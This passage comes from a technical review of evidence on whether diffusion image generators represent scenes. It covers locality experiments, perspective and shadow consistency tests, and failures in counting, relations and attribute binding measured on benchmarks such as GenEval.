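The models with built-in locality show that this effect is causal. With the same data and the same kind of condition, forcing each region to depend only on nearby pixels and nearby location markers raised the limit from 2 objects to 9. A generator can therefore draw a new arrangement of nine objects without representing all nine together. However, the condition supplied the locations, so the model did not have to invent a layout. The test also counted objects without checking whether their shadows or overlaps made sense.

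Bradley then examined SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion v1, with a prompt that described a horse between a dog and a cat. The estimate at a given position depended mostly on nearby positions, especially when little noise remained. But removing a word from the prompt changed the estimate by nearly the same amount at different places in the picture. SDXL rarely put all three animals in the positions the prompt described.

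SDXL might still separate concepts inside its activations, even though "watercolour" and "cat" affect the same pixels. Bradley found that activations for two animals, or for two art styles, were 1.4 to 1.6 times as similar as those for an animal and a style. The ratio was 1.42 for the output pixels and 1.31 for the latent, so the activations have a modest advantage. Bradley calls the SDXL experiments only suggestive.

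### What would tell a mosaic from a scene model?

One test is how the agreement between two parts of a picture changes with distance. In a strict mosaic, it should weaken once the parts are farther apart than the largest window. If a single representation of the scene determines both parts, they should agree at any distance, provided the scene connects them.

Evidence for a scene model has to come from distant parts of an image agreeing in a way that depends on geometry, as the shadows of two chairs do when a lamp stands between them. Matching colours at opposite ends of a sofa would not be enough, because attention can copy a colour. The arrangement should also be unusual, because a network could have learned common ones as flat templates. The test should control for position in the frame too, since position can account for much of a face.

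Editing activations also tests this idea. Kamb and Ganguli's formula has no internal variables except the weights on training patches, so it contains no depth map to change. When Chen and colleagues edited activations early in generation, the main object moved although the prompt and starting noise stayed the same. A theory based only on local matching does not predict that a linear probe's reading of the layout could be used to control the image so effectively. But the result is compatible with a network that sets a layout early and then fills it in by local matching, because the later steps would complete whatever outline the edit had produced.

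### Layout first, local filling later

In *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence for such a mixed process by limiting how far attention reaches in two pretrained transformers. In DiT-XL, which generates images of a requested class, they let each position attend only to a seven-by-seven window on a 16-by-16 grid, while the class label still reached every position. With this limit at every step, the model responded to a request for a golden retriever by filling the image with a patchwork of small dogs that merged smoothly into one another, rather than drawing a single dog.

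They then restored full attention for only part of the process. On a scale where 1 is pure noise and 0 is the finished picture, full attention between 0.7 and 0.2 was enough to produce one coherent dog, even with limited attention before and after. The reverse schedule, with full attention only outside that range, did much worse. Both schedules use full attention over half of the scale, so the difference comes from when the network can relate distant regions.

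The experiment may have exaggerated the damage, because the network was trained with full attention and the limit put it in unfamiliar conditions. The limited network was also not strictly local, since information could still travel between windows through successive layers. Near the end of generation, it was less local than Kamb and Ganguli's formula, because seven positions cover 112 of the picture's 256 pixels.

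In the other transformer, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, limiting attention changed the network's estimates most when the picture was still almost pure noise, which better fits the idea that layout comes first. In DiT-XL, the samples suggest that local attention is also tolerable at the very start, before there is much of a picture to organise.

*Can We Achieve Efficient Diffusion without Self-Attention?* (2025) reports an apparently conflicting result. Pictures remained coherent when all the self-attention in Stable Diffusion was replaced with attention limited to a window 13 positions wide. In a U-Net, however, such a window is local only on the fine grids. It spans most of a 16-by-16 grid and all of an 8-by-8 one, so the coarse layers could still coordinate the whole picture, whereas DiT-XL has no coarser grids that could do this.

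Zhang and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with r². They added increasing amounts of noise to clean pictures and had the networks restore them. The error per pixel rose smoothly, but the class of the restored picture changed abruptly past a certain noise level. A restored picture can therefore score well on a pixel measure and still show something completely different from the original, so a formula with an r² of 0.95 could miss some of what makes a scene coherent.

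Why should distant context matter most while the identity of the picture is being settled? Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical answer in *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation*. They divide a picture into a patch A, the ring B around it and everything else, C, and use

I(A; C | B) = I(A; B and C) − I(A; B)

where I(A; B) is the amount of information that B carries about A. The result is what the distant region C adds once the ring is known. If it is zero, a local denoiser loses nothing. *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* (2025) had already shown that local denoising is enough at a given noise level if this quantity dies away within a fixed distance.

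Liu and colleagues assume that distant regions of a picture are related partly because they share a cause. Stripes on one side predict stripes on the other, since both depend on whether the animal is a zebra. At low noise, the ring around a patch already reveals the species, so more distant regions add little. At very high noise, even the whole picture doesn't reveal it. Distant context helps at noise levels in between. Under this assumption, they prove that it can matter only while the picture's class is being decided.

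A shared cause could be a class label or part of a scene, such as the position of a lamp. The theorem holds for either, so it cannot show which one a generator represents. Their experiment on Stable Diffusion 3 suggests how much a caption accounts for. They measured how much the network's estimates changed when they limited its attention, with and without a description of the scene. A five-word description reduced the change by 20.7%, and one of 35 to 39 words reduced it by 24.4%, so most of the need for distant context remained even with a long description. Some of the remaining change may reflect object positions or lighting, which captions often don't specify, but some may be an effect of disrupting the network.

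The mixed view fits Chen and colleagues' experiments, in which edits after the first few steps could no longer move the main object. It also fits Bradley's theory, in which conditions can establish the number and position of objects at high noise and local denoising can supply the rest. On this view, the mosaic theory describes well how a generator finishes a coat or a brick wall, and the argument about world models concerns only the earlier, global stage. That stage might compute distances and surfaces, or only a flat arrangement of outlines, each labeled with a class.

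Combining the two kinds of experiment would help separate these possibilities. Researchers could edit a generator's early depth reading so that the wall behind a car moves farther away while every outline stays fixed, then run the remaining steps twice, once with attention limited to small windows and once with full attention. If the wall's texture became finer and its blur increased even with limited attention, the early stage would have passed on distance as well as outlines, in a form that local filling could use. If those changes appeared only with full attention, the later steps would still depend on global information. If the wall looked the same even with full attention, while matched edits to the outlines still moved objects, the layout would be better described as a flat arrangement.

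## Why do generated images get shadows and perspective wrong?

Perspective and cast shadows follow exact rules that relate distant parts of a picture. Generated images often break these rules, sometimes by a few degrees and sometimes by putting two shadows on opposite sides of their objects. Small errors are weak evidence that a generator lacks a model of the scene, because people overlook them too, but large errors are stronger evidence. The tests so far suggest that recent generators usually get rough directions right but are less reliable on exact projection.

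### Where parallel lines meet

A simple camera projects a point at (X, Y, Z), where Z is its distance in front of the camera, to the position (fX/Z, fY/Z) in the picture. Suppose the focal length f is 100 pixels, and a straight road lies 1 metre below the camera, with its edges 2 metres to the left and right. The left edge appears at (−100, −50) at a distance of 2 metres, (−50, −25) at 4 metres, and (−2, −1) at 100 metres. The right edge appears at (100, −50), (50, −25) and (2, −1) at the same distances. As the distance increases, both edges approach their vanishing point at (0, 0).

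Every other line parallel to the road must also pass through the vanishing point at (0, 0) in the image. A roofline 4 metres to the right of the camera and 3 metres above it appears at (200, 150) at a distance of 2 metres and at (100, 75) at 4 metres. If a generator puts the far end at (100, 90) instead, the line passes 30 pixels above the vanishing point, an error of about 17 degrees as seen from the camera.

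A roof that rises from 3 metres to 3.6 metres over the same distance would produce the same line, so this miss doesn't prove a violation. Okumura, Shiohara and Yamasaki (2025) point out in *ControlVP* that a single picture doesn't determine which lines are parallel in the scene, so a judge has to assume that the building is ordinary. The example also shows how a generator could get depth right and perspective wrong, since both rooflines run from 2 to 4 metres away.

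*Equidistant Intervals in Perspective Photographs and Paintings* argues that a complete study of perspective must check distances as well as vanishing points. If a mark painted on the road 2 metres from the camera appears 50 pixels below the vanishing point, marks at 4 and 6 metres should appear 25 and about 17 pixels below it. A picture that spaces these marks evenly has the perspective wrong, even if all its lines meet at the vanishing point.

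### Where shadow lines meet

Light travels in a straight line from its source past a point on an object to that point's shadow, and projection keeps straight lines straight. In a picture, lines drawn from shadow points through the object points that cast them must therefore all meet at the image of the light source. Farid (2022), in *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, explains that this holds for a desk lamp or the sun and for any surface the shadow falls on, if one light source dominates. The meeting point may lie outside the frame. If the light is behind the camera, each line reaches the meeting point when extended backward, from the object point through the shadow point.

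Suppose the same camera looks at a lamp that appears at (0, 50), with three posts standing near it.

| Post | Top of post | Tip of shadow | Height at which the line crosses x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (−20, 20) | (−50, −25) | 50 |
| Right | (40, 20) | (100, −25) | 50 |
| Near, correct shadow | (25, 25) | (100, −50) | 50 |
| Near, wrong shadow | (25, 25) | (50, −50) | 100 |

The wrong shadow still falls to the right and towards the viewer, and it would look fine on its own. It is wrong only in relation to the lamp and the other two shadows. When the lamp is out of view, this test needs at least three lines, because any two lines that aren't parallel meet somewhere.

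An artist can satisfy both rules with a ruler, by choosing a point on the paper and drawing every line towards it. So a picture that passes these tests doesn't prove that its generator represents depth. It does show that parts of the picture that are far apart are consistent with each other, which a patch mosaic could not ensure.

Farid applied the tests to DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator. In all 25 pictures of a kitchen with a tiled floor, the lines between the tiles met correctly to within a few pixels, but the counter-top's vanishing point didn't fit the floor's. None of 25 pictures of three cubes on a sunny pavement was consistent with a single light source, though most looked plausible. Reflections were much worse. In 22 of 25 pictures of a toy dinosaur and its reflection, the reflection was obviously disconnected from the scene, presumably because mirrors are rarer in the training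 images.

### Classifiers that receive only geometry

Drawing lines by hand is too slow for large collections of pictures, so Sarkar and colleagues automated the comparison. They captioned 400,000 indoor photographs and 125,000 street photographs with two pretrained networks, then used the captions to generate pictures with Stable Diffusion XL, Kandinsky 3, DeepFloyd IF and PixArt-α.

Generated pictures often contain pixel patterns that reveal they are generated, even when their geometry is correct. To find pictures without such obvious clues, the researchers trained an ordinary classifier on the pixels of real photographs and Kandinsky pictures. It was 97.4% accurate on indoor pictures, and the group on which it did no better than chance included only 13,840 of the 315,000 generated indoor test pictures. It misclassified every picture in another group, real or generated.

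The researchers then used pretrained networks to extract three kinds of information from the pictures and trained a separate classifier on each, without giving any of the classifiers the pixels. The first classifier received line segments. The second received a perspective field, a map of which way is up at each pixel and how far the pixel lies above or below the horizon. The third received the outlines of objects and their shadows.

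They reported results as the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. Zhan and colleagues used the same measure for pairs of regions, but on a scale where guessing gives 50 instead of 0.5. Suppose two real pictures get "generated" scores of 0.2 and 0.6, and two generated pictures get 0.5 and 0.9. The generated picture has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of one real and one generated picture, so the AUC is 0.75.

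The three classifiers had AUCs from 0.72 to 0.97. The line-segment classifier scored 0.82 on the indoor pictures where the pixel classifier scored 0.51, and the perspective-field classifier scored 0.84 on the equivalent outdoor pictures. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that current generators cannot reliably reproduce the geometry of real images.

### A difference need not be an error

An AUC of 0.82 means that the two groups differ in some way the classifier can use, not that 82% of generated pictures contain a geometric mistake. If generated rooms had fewer shelves, for example, they would have fewer lines, and a classifier could use that difference even if every line were correct.

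Part of the result does come from such differences. In a supplementary test, the researchers gave a simple model only summary statistics, such as the number and average length of the lines or the number of shadows. The model scored between 0.58 and 0.75, even though none of these statistics can show a violation of projective geometry. The full classifiers did better, but their extra accuracy could come from subtler differences in composition as well as from geometric errors.

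The camera's position is another possible explanation. The perspective fields of real and generated pictures differed in their average tilt and the angles they covered. The outdoor photographs came from two collections of street scenes, one of them made for driving research, and such photographs tend to be taken from a typical viewpoint. A caption such as "a street with parked cars" describes the subject but not the camera's height or lens, so using the same captions doesn't remove this difference.

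To guard against such bias, the researchers also tested the classifiers on 1,000 newer photographs from social media and other online sources. For indoor scenes, the line and perspective classifiers still scored above 0.84 against both Stable Diffusion XL and PixArt-α. A quirk of the original collections is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, although amateur photographs may also differ in composition from generated images.

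The pretrained networks that extract the geometry learned mostly from real photographs, so odd textures in a generated picture could disturb their output even if the picture's geometry were perfect. Pixel artefacts would then affect the "geometry only" classifiers indirectly. Selecting pictures that fool one pixel classifier reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

The evidence that generators share a difficulty with projection is mixed. Classifiers trained on Kandinsky pictures also worked on pictures from DALL-E 3, Adobe Firefly, PixArt-α and Stable Diffusion XL, as one would expect from a shared difficulty, but they worked poorly on DeepFloyd pictures. A classifier trained on DeepFloyd pictures could detect them but did poorly on pictures from the other generators, which suggests that some of what the classifiers learn is specific to a generator.

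The best evidence that the errors are real comes from the examples. The researchers used Grad-CAM, which marks the parts of an input that most influenced a classifier. It often marked mistakes that a person can confirm, including cars on one street with shadows in different directions. They describe other marked problems as plausible but difficult to check. These examples show that serious errors occur, but not how often.

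Running the classifiers on computer-rendered scenes would be a useful control, because the geometry of these scenes is exact by construction but their composition differs from that of photographs. If the classifiers labeled these scenes as generated, they would be responding to something other than broken geometry.

### Measurements on newer generators

Okumura and colleagues directly measured vanishing points in pictures of buildings along straight roads. They marked where the lines should meet, ran a vanishing-point detector on each picture, and calculated the angle between the marked point and the nearest detected point.

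| Generator | Pictures | Within 3° | Within 5° | Within 10° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 250 | 61.0% | 76.5% | 90.8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 50 | 70.0% | 88.0% | 98.0% |
| PixArt-α | 50 | 76.0% | 92.0% | 94.0% |

Large errors were uncommon, but between a quarter and two-fifths of the vanishing points were off by more than 3 degrees. The detector may have caused some of these errors, and the table has no row for real photographs to compare against. The collection may also contain more faulty pictures than usual, because the researchers built it to test a tool for correcting perspective. However, choosing the nearest detected point favours the generator, because a picture can contain one good vanishing point and several stray lines.

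*Where Did the Light Come From?* (Morita, Kitada and colleagues, 2026) tested newer systems on 458 real photographs, each with one object's shadow removed. A language model that can read images wrote a request for an image generator to add the shadow, without giving its direction. Another run of such a model then classified the new shadow as pointing left, down or right.

When the same reader judged every model's images, the new shadow matched the real direction in 79.7% of cases for FLUX.1-Kontext-dev, 79.0% for Gemini-3-pro-image, 73.4% for gpt-image-2 and 61.0% for OmniGen2, with each direction weighted equally. Guessing would give 33.3%. The reader made mistakes, and human judges put FLUX's success rate at 85.9%. Students asked to work out the missing shadow's direction were right 85.7% of the time, but they answered a different kind of question and saw only 80 of the scenes.

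These generators use information about lighting from elsewhere in the photograph. They could often do this without representing a lamp, by following a rule that new shadows should point the same way as nearby ones. The three directions are also so coarse that the wrong shadow in the table of posts would probably pass. Since each photograph already contained consistent lighting, the test doesn't show whether a generator can invent consistent lighting for a whole scene. *GenOlympiad* (2026) gives frontier generators low scores on much harder prompts, but it combines physical and spatial consistency with many other skills.

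### Three explanations for the errors

One explanation is that generators have no scene model and rely on surface statistics. That would account for DALL-E 2's tiles, which were consistent with one another but not with the counter-top. It doesn't easily explain why newer generators add a missing shadow in the right direction, unless they have learned statistical rules that span the whole picture. Such rules would differ little from a crude representation of the lighting.

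A generator might instead have an approximate model, good enough to order surfaces by distance and light a scene roughly from one side, but without exact positions or angles. This fits the findings that most vanishing points were within 10 degrees but many were not within 3, and that depth probes mostly recover relative depth.

*Enhancing Diffusion Models with 3D Perspective Geometry Constraints* (2023) notes that most training losses measure image quality or how well a picture follows the prompt, so a network can neglect perspective and shadows. A single misplaced line also has little effect on the loss. A roofline 200 pixels long crosses about 25 of the 4,096 positions in Stable Diffusion's latent. Shifting it slightly changes the loss only at those positions and their neighbours, while the colour of the sky may affect a thousand.

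A generator could also have an accurate internal model and lose accuracy while turning it into pixels. Sarkar and colleagues lean toward this view, writing that generators cannot fully translate their apparent understanding into accurate geometry. The loss might occur in the decoder or in the late denoising steps, where the network fills in detail mostly from nearby positions. One can check the decoder by compressing a photograph with known vanishing points, decoding it and measuring the lines again. To check the denoising steps, one could train a probe to read the vanishing point or the lamp's position early in generation and see whether its readings are more consistent than the geometry of the finished picture.

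Sarkar and colleagues examined only finished pictures, so their results can't separate these explanations. Existing probes have found no sign of an exact model inside the generators. El Banani and colleagues' readings of surface directions were about 25 degrees off, although a better probe might find more. An approximate model fits the evidence best for now, but a good set of long-range statistical rules could look much the same.

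### Would people pass the same test?

People are poor at noticing these errors. *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?* reports seven experiments in which people had only a limited ability to tell consistent shadows and reflections from inconsistent ones, depending partly on the size of the inconsistency. *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?* describes an earlier experiment by Farid and Bravo with computer-drawn scenes. Observers almost always detected the problem when shadows ran in opposite directions, but did only slightly better than chance when the shadows came from two lamps on the same side of the room.

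People in Morita and colleagues' study could also detect large shadow errors. They chose the correct picture 90.9% of the time when the alternative had a mirrored shadow, which typically pointed about 150 degrees away from the true direction.

People can therefore be generous when they rate generated pictures. *IMAGINE-E* (2025) concludes that most of the six generators it tested match real perspective well, and FLUX.1 received the highest human score for perspective. But when Okumura and colleagues measured a version of FLUX.1, they found that 30% of the vanishing points in its images were off by more than 3 degrees.

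People also find it hard to draw perspective correctly. In experiments described in *Further Empirical Evidence on Patrick Hughes' Reverspectives*, people reproduced perspective structures imprecisely and tended to turn receding surfaces towards the viewer. Perspective appears late in children's drawings, according to *The primacy of social over visual perspective-taking*, because young children draw an object's general features and ignore how it looks from one viewpoint. Even trained artists have broken the rules of perspective since Leon Battista Alberti set them out in 1435, according to *Varieties of pictorial vision*, because correct perspective often looked wrong.

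People often get perspective wrong when they draw a room, but we don't conclude that they lack a model of the rooms they walk through. A generator's failure to produce exact projections is therefore weak evidence that it lacks such a model. The comparison is limited, though, because a person drawing a room has to turn a view into hand movements with little practice, whereas a generator only produces pictures and has trained on a vast number of them, including many photographs with nearly exact projection. If it represented surfaces and cameras accurately, we would expect it to have learned to use those representations.

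Checking images for exact projection is a fair test only if the claim is that the generator computes exact projections. If the claim is that it has a usable model of the scene, it is fairer to check for errors that people notice at once. Two chairs lit from different sides are stronger evidence against such a model than a roofline that is off by 4 degrees.

### Drawing the depth map along with the picture

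If generators lack an adequate scene model, making them produce one explicitly should help. In *Towards Spatially Consistent Image Generation*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) had Stable Diffusion 2.1 generate the picture together with a depth map, a map of surface directions, a division of the scene into objects, and a line drawing.

The researchers kept the original network for the picture and made a second branch from the same network by adding small trainable parts to its self-attention layers. A separate encoder compressed the four descriptions into one latent, which the second branch learned to denoise. At each step, the two branches exchanged information through attention in both directions between positions in the picture and positions in the descriptions. The researchers weakened this exchange in the outer layers and at the very early and late steps, where it tended to damage the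 picture. They trained on 542,000 pictures from the original model's training collection, and pretrained estimators supplied the four descriptions.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared images from joint generation with those from the original generator and chose which better reflected a real physical scene. For crowded scenes with three to five kinds of object, it chose joint generation in 44.3% of cases and the original in 16.3%, with the rest tied. Joint generation also scored higher on a program that predicts human preferences. On general prompts, it raised the score from 0.30 to 0.44, though doubling the original model's denoising steps raised it to 0.36, nearly half of that gain. In crowded scenes, joint generation raised the score from −0.74 to −0.57, while doubling the steps made almost no difference.

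This is only indirect evidence about geometry. Morita and colleagues found that GPT-5, a later model than GPT-4o, picked the correct shadow over a mirrored one 54.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. *IMAGINE-E* found that GPT-4o's scores for perspective agreed fairly well with human scores, but people also overlook small errors. Joint generation may have produced better-separated objects and fewer distorted walls without making more lines meet where they should. In *SpatialReward*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) likewise reward generators for correct positions and depth order, which a picture can have even if its rooflines miss the vanishing point.

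If the original network had accurate depth information and fully used it, generating a depth map as well should have added little. The improvement therefore implies that either the information was too crude or the network wasn't using all of it. As with Vision Banana, success after light additional training suggests that much of the necessary information was already there, as Lee and colleagues assume. But the maps from specialist networks may also have taught the second branch something new.

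*ControlVP* gives a reason to doubt that more depth information alone would fix perspective. One of its comparison methods redrew faulty parts of buildings using a depth map estimated from the faulty picture. On Stable Diffusion pictures, this raised the share of vanishing points within 3 degrees from 61.0% to 64.2%, no more than redrawing the same areas without a depth map (64.3%). The estimated depth map had the same distortion as the picture, so it did not show where the edges should have gone. Redrawing from building outlines that a person had corrected raised the share to 73.1%.

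The same could happen when a generator produces its own depth map, since the picture and the depth map can agree while both contain the same crooked wall. Testing whether joint generation improves projection would require measuring vanishing points and shadow lines in the generated pictures. Comparison with a model whose second branch generates something without geometric content, such as a map of colours, would show how much of any gain comes from the extra computation and training.

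## Why do generators miscount, swap attributes and reverse who does what?

Shadow and perspective errors make a picture internally inconsistent, while most miscounts and reversed roles only make it fail to match the prompt. If a generator draws three cars when asked for "five cars on the street", the cars may be correctly lit and in good perspective, and someone who hadn't read the prompt would see nothing wrong. The miscount shows that the word "five" failed to control the result, but it doesn't show that the network lacked a coherent scene to draw.

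A counting error is drawing the wrong number of objects, such as three cars when the prompt asks for five. A spatial-relation error puts objects in the wrong arrangement, so "a dog to the right of a teddy bear" produces a dog on the left. An attribute-binding error gives a property to the wrong thing, so "a brown dog and a black cat" becomes a black dog and a brown cat, or the colour ends up on the background. A role-reversal error swaps who acts and who is acted on, so "a mouse chasing a cat" produces a cat chasing a mouse.

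### Fifteen relations in DALL-E 2

Conwell and Ullman (2022), in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, ran an early systematic test of how DALL-E 2 handles relations. They chose eight physical relations, such as *in*, *on* and *tied to*, and seven that involve an agent, such as *pushing*, *kicking* and *helping*. For each relation, they made five short prompts, such as "a box on a knife", by drawing at random from six objects and six agents, among them a teacup, a knife, a robot and an iguana. They collected 18 pictures for each of the 75 prompts.

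The 169 participants each saw ten prompts with their pictures and selected every picture that matched. On average, they judged about 22% of the pictures to match, with a higher rate for prompts with agents (28%) than for physical ones (17%). No relation had an average significantly above 50%, and only *touching*, *helping* and *kicking* were significantly above 25%.

Even for *touching*, the relation with the highest average (42%), results varied with the objects involved. Participants accepted 87% of the pictures for "a child touching a bowl" but only 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana". In a separate illustration, DALL-E 2 easily drew "a spoon in a cup" but not "a cup on a spoon". Conwell and Ullman argue that the correct picture probably came from the many training pictures of spoons in cups, because exchanging the objects should make little difference to a generator that represented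 the relation itself.

These results come from a 2022 generator, and some of the prompts were hard for reasons other than language. A box balanced on a knife is hard to draw convincingly, and a picture that wrongly showed the knife beside the box could easily be more plausible.

### Reversed prompts in DALL-E 3

Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave the same set of prompts to DALL-E 3 in *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*. They first reworded 25 of them, mostly because the system rejected words such as "kicking". A language model normally rewrites prompts for DALL-E 3. The researchers told the system not to do this and repeated any request whose prompt was changed anyway, so their pictures are better evidence about the generator itself than pictures from the ordinary product.

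People accepted more of DALL-E 3's pictures than DALL-E 2's for every relation tested. For *in*, *on* and *near*, average agreement rose from below 40% to above 80%. The researchers then swapped the two objects in 30 of the prompts, turning "a tiger chasing a rabbit" into "a rabbit chasing a tiger". Agreement was significantly lower for the reversed prompts, falling especially sharply for *chasing* and substantially for *in* and *on*.

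Some relations, such as *near* and *touching*, serve as controls because "A near B" means the same as "B near A". Reversing these prompts made almost no difference, so changing the word order was not harmful in itself. Reversing *helping* prompts also made little difference, although their meaning does depend on the order. This is likely because a picture of two robots working together can illustrate either robot helping the other. Conwell and Ullman had already suggested that this kind of ambiguity made *helping* look easier than it was.

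The last experiment used 60 prompts with three objects and two relations, such as "a spoon tied to a box, with the box near a cylinder". Agreement was fairly high for a few combinations, including *in* with *in*, but low for most. By these tests, DALL-E 3 had become much better at common relations but still could not reliably recombine them.

### How the words could lose control

One proposed mechanism is that the network has no separate slot for each object. A diffusion model's activations belong to positions in a grid rather than to objects, so the number of cars in an image is a property of the whole layout, and no activation has to record it. The word "five" is available at every position, but it doesn't indicate whether the car at a given position is the third or the sixth. Without slots, the network also has no fixed place to store "brown" together with "dog" and apart from "cat".

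Bradley's experiments fit this explanation fairly well. Location markers acted as slots, letting a small model draw more objects than it had seen in any training scene. But newer generators usually draw two, three or four objects correctly without built-in slots, so either slots aren't needed for so few objects or training has produced something that serves the same purpose.

Another proposed mechanism is leakage between prompt words in cross-attention, the layers where each position in the picture takes in a weighted mix of the words. Suppose the prompt is "a green bus and a purple microwave", and consider only the two colour words. If a position on the bus scores 3 for "green" and 0 for "purple", the softmax gives them weights of 0.95 and 0.05, and the bus should come out green. If the scores are 1 and 0.8, the weights are 0.55 and 0.45, and the position takes in almost as much purple as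 green. The formula doesn't tie "green" to the same region as "bus", so the network has to learn that link.

Yiflach, Atzmon and Chechik (2025), in *Data-Driven Loss Functions for Inference-Time Optimization in Text-to-Image*, found direct evidence that words leave traces in each other's attention maps. They ran generators backwards on existing pictures, from image to noise, and recorded which positions attended to each of two objects. They then trained a classifier to predict from these two maps whether one object was left of, right of, above or below the other. The classifier did well in training but failed when they used it to guide generation.

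To find out why, they took a picture of a dog to the left of a cat and ran the generator backwards with a prompt that put the dog above the cat. The classifier output "above". It had learned to detect a trace of the relation word in the maps for "dog" and "cat" instead of comparing the animals' positions. This shows that the relation word leaks into those maps, but not that the leakage causes misplaced objects. The leaked word matched the prompt, so the maps contained information about the requested relation even though the picture showed a different one.

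The third mechanism is a bias toward common scenes over rare ones. "A tiger chasing a rabbit" and "a rabbit chasing a tiger" contain the same words. If the network encodes which words are present but only weakly encodes their order, both prompts will lead to the same likely picture, in which the tiger chases the rabbit. Early in generation, when the layout forms, the latent is too noisy to provide much evidence against that picture.

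The different results for spoons in cups and cups on spoons support this explanation, as do the results for *chasing*. Fu and colleagues also tested it across all the pictures in the reversal experiment, using the language model GPT-3 to estimate how probable each prompt was. More probable prompts produced better matches, but the rank correlation was only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in rank. The estimate adds up the log-probabilities of all the words, so it is lower for longer prompts as well as for odder scenes. A better measure of oddness might reveal a stronger relationship, but this result gives the explanation very little support.

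Generators also do more than retrieve the nearest familiar picture. In *GenEval*, Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) searched LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web images, for real pictures that matched their prompts. For prompts with two objects in two specified colours, none of the retrieved pictures was correct, while Stable Diffusion 2.1 got 17% right and IF-XL got 35%. The search may have missed suitable pictures, but prompts such as "a blue cow" seldom have an exact match among real images.

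### How GenEval scores a picture

GenEval tests image generators with 553 prompts and scores the pictures automatically. Its six tasks are single objects, pairs of objects, counting, colours, position, and binding two colours to two objects. The generator draws four pictures for each prompt, and each picture passes or fails as a whole.

An object detector first draws a box around each object it finds. For counting, the number of detected objects must equal the number in the prompt, which is always two, three or four. For position, the program compares the centres of the boxes. If the prompt is "a photo of a dog right of a teddy bear" and the dog's centre is 300 pixels from the left edge while the teddy bear's is 180, the picture passes because the dog is far enough to the right. For colour, the program cuts out the object, replaces its background with grey, and uses CLIP, a network that matches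 pictures with captions, to choose the colour name that fits best.

The position task therefore tests only where objects appear on a flat picture. Its prompts never use "in front of" or "behind", so a generator with no representation of depth could get every one right.

The scores for the first two generators in the table come from Ghosh and colleagues. The rest come from the technical report *Nucleus-Image* (2026), in which the Nucleus AI Team compares its own generator with others. A score of 1 means every picture passed.

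| Generator | Position | Counting | Attribute binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| FLUX.1 dev | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Seedream 3.0 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| GPT Image 1 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Nucleus-Image | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

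FLUX.1 dev's position score is about what it would be if the position words had no effect. The prompts use four directions equally often, so a generator that ignored the direction would be right about a quarter of the time when it drew both objects. FLUX scored 0.81 on the task that requires only a pair of objects, so its expected position score would be about 0.20 if it ignored direction. But FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large both count fairly well.

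Nucleus-Image, by contrast, is the best of these generators at positioning objects but is worse than Qwen-Image at counting them. The errors therefore probably don't share a single cause. Ghosh and colleagues found another sign of this in three sizes of the IF generator that used the same text encoder. The binding score rose from 0.14 in the smallest to 0.35 in the largest, while the position score rose only from 0.10 to 0.13. The largest version also tended to put the first object mentioned in the prompt on the left.

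T2I-CompBench++ covers more kinds of prompt, including textures, shapes, depth relations such as "behind", and interactions such as "holding". Shahabadi, Sepasian and colleagues ran it on six generators in *Infinity and Beyond* (2025). Scores for giving objects the right colour ranged from 0.41 to 0.83. Scores for interactions ranged only from 0.308 to 0.316, probably because the measure is insensitive rather than because the generators are equally capable. This is unfortunate because interactions are the category closest to role reversal.

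They compared the small and large versions of Infinity, which builds a picture from coarse to fine instead of removing noise. The large version scored much higher on flat spatial relations (0.37 compared with 0.24) but about the same on depth relations (0.41 for both). Placing objects correctly on the picture plane and in depth may be partly separate abilities, though the scores depend on how well the automatic judge handles each kind of relation.

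### A judge that fell behind

When GenEval came out, its automatic judge agreed with human annotators on 83% of pictures, while annotators agreed with each other on 88%. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked the judge again in *GenEval 2*, collecting more than 23,000 human judgements on eight generators, with three annotators per picture. The judge's score was within 2.4 points of the human one for Stable Diffusion 2.1, but 17.7 points below it for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, where the judge passed 75.4% of pictures and people passed 93.1%.

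The judge's detector was trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 kinds of object, and it stayed the same as newer generators produced pictures that looked less and less like those photographs. In one case, it labelled a correctly placed toothbrush a bird. Kamath and colleagues suggest that this happened because birds in COCO tend to appear in the sky and toothbrushes in bathrooms or hands. If so, the detector was relying on the sort of surface statistics that sceptics attribute to the generators. The judge's rule for position also worked poorly for prompts such as "a suitcase under a table", because the boxes around the two objects overlap heavily in a correct picture.

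By human judgement, the best generators already had almost no room left to improve on GenEval. With more detailed versions of the prompts, the four strongest in the study scored between 94.8% and 96.7%. Many of the failures that GenEval's judge still reports are judging errors. In *EPIC* (2026), a study of a method for improving prompt-following, the judge failed 227 pictures, but the language model GPT-5.5 rated 190 of them correct.

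The low position scores in the table are therefore probably somewhat too low, and small differences between the newer generators mean little. But people confirmed FLUX's weakness on the harder prompts of GenEval 2.

### Counts up to seven and animals that chase

GenEval 2 has 800 prompts built from "atoms". Each object, property, number or relation is one atom, so "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five. The prompts contain three to ten atoms, specify up to seven objects of a kind, and include the relations "in front of" and "behind". They combine words mostly at random, as in "a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo". Human annotators checked every atom separately.

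| Generator | Objects | Properties | Counts | Positions | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 55.1% | 30.4% | 22.3% | 11.7% | 17.8% |
| FLUX.1 dev | 88.4% | 68.3% | 55.6% | 37.0% | 44.4% |
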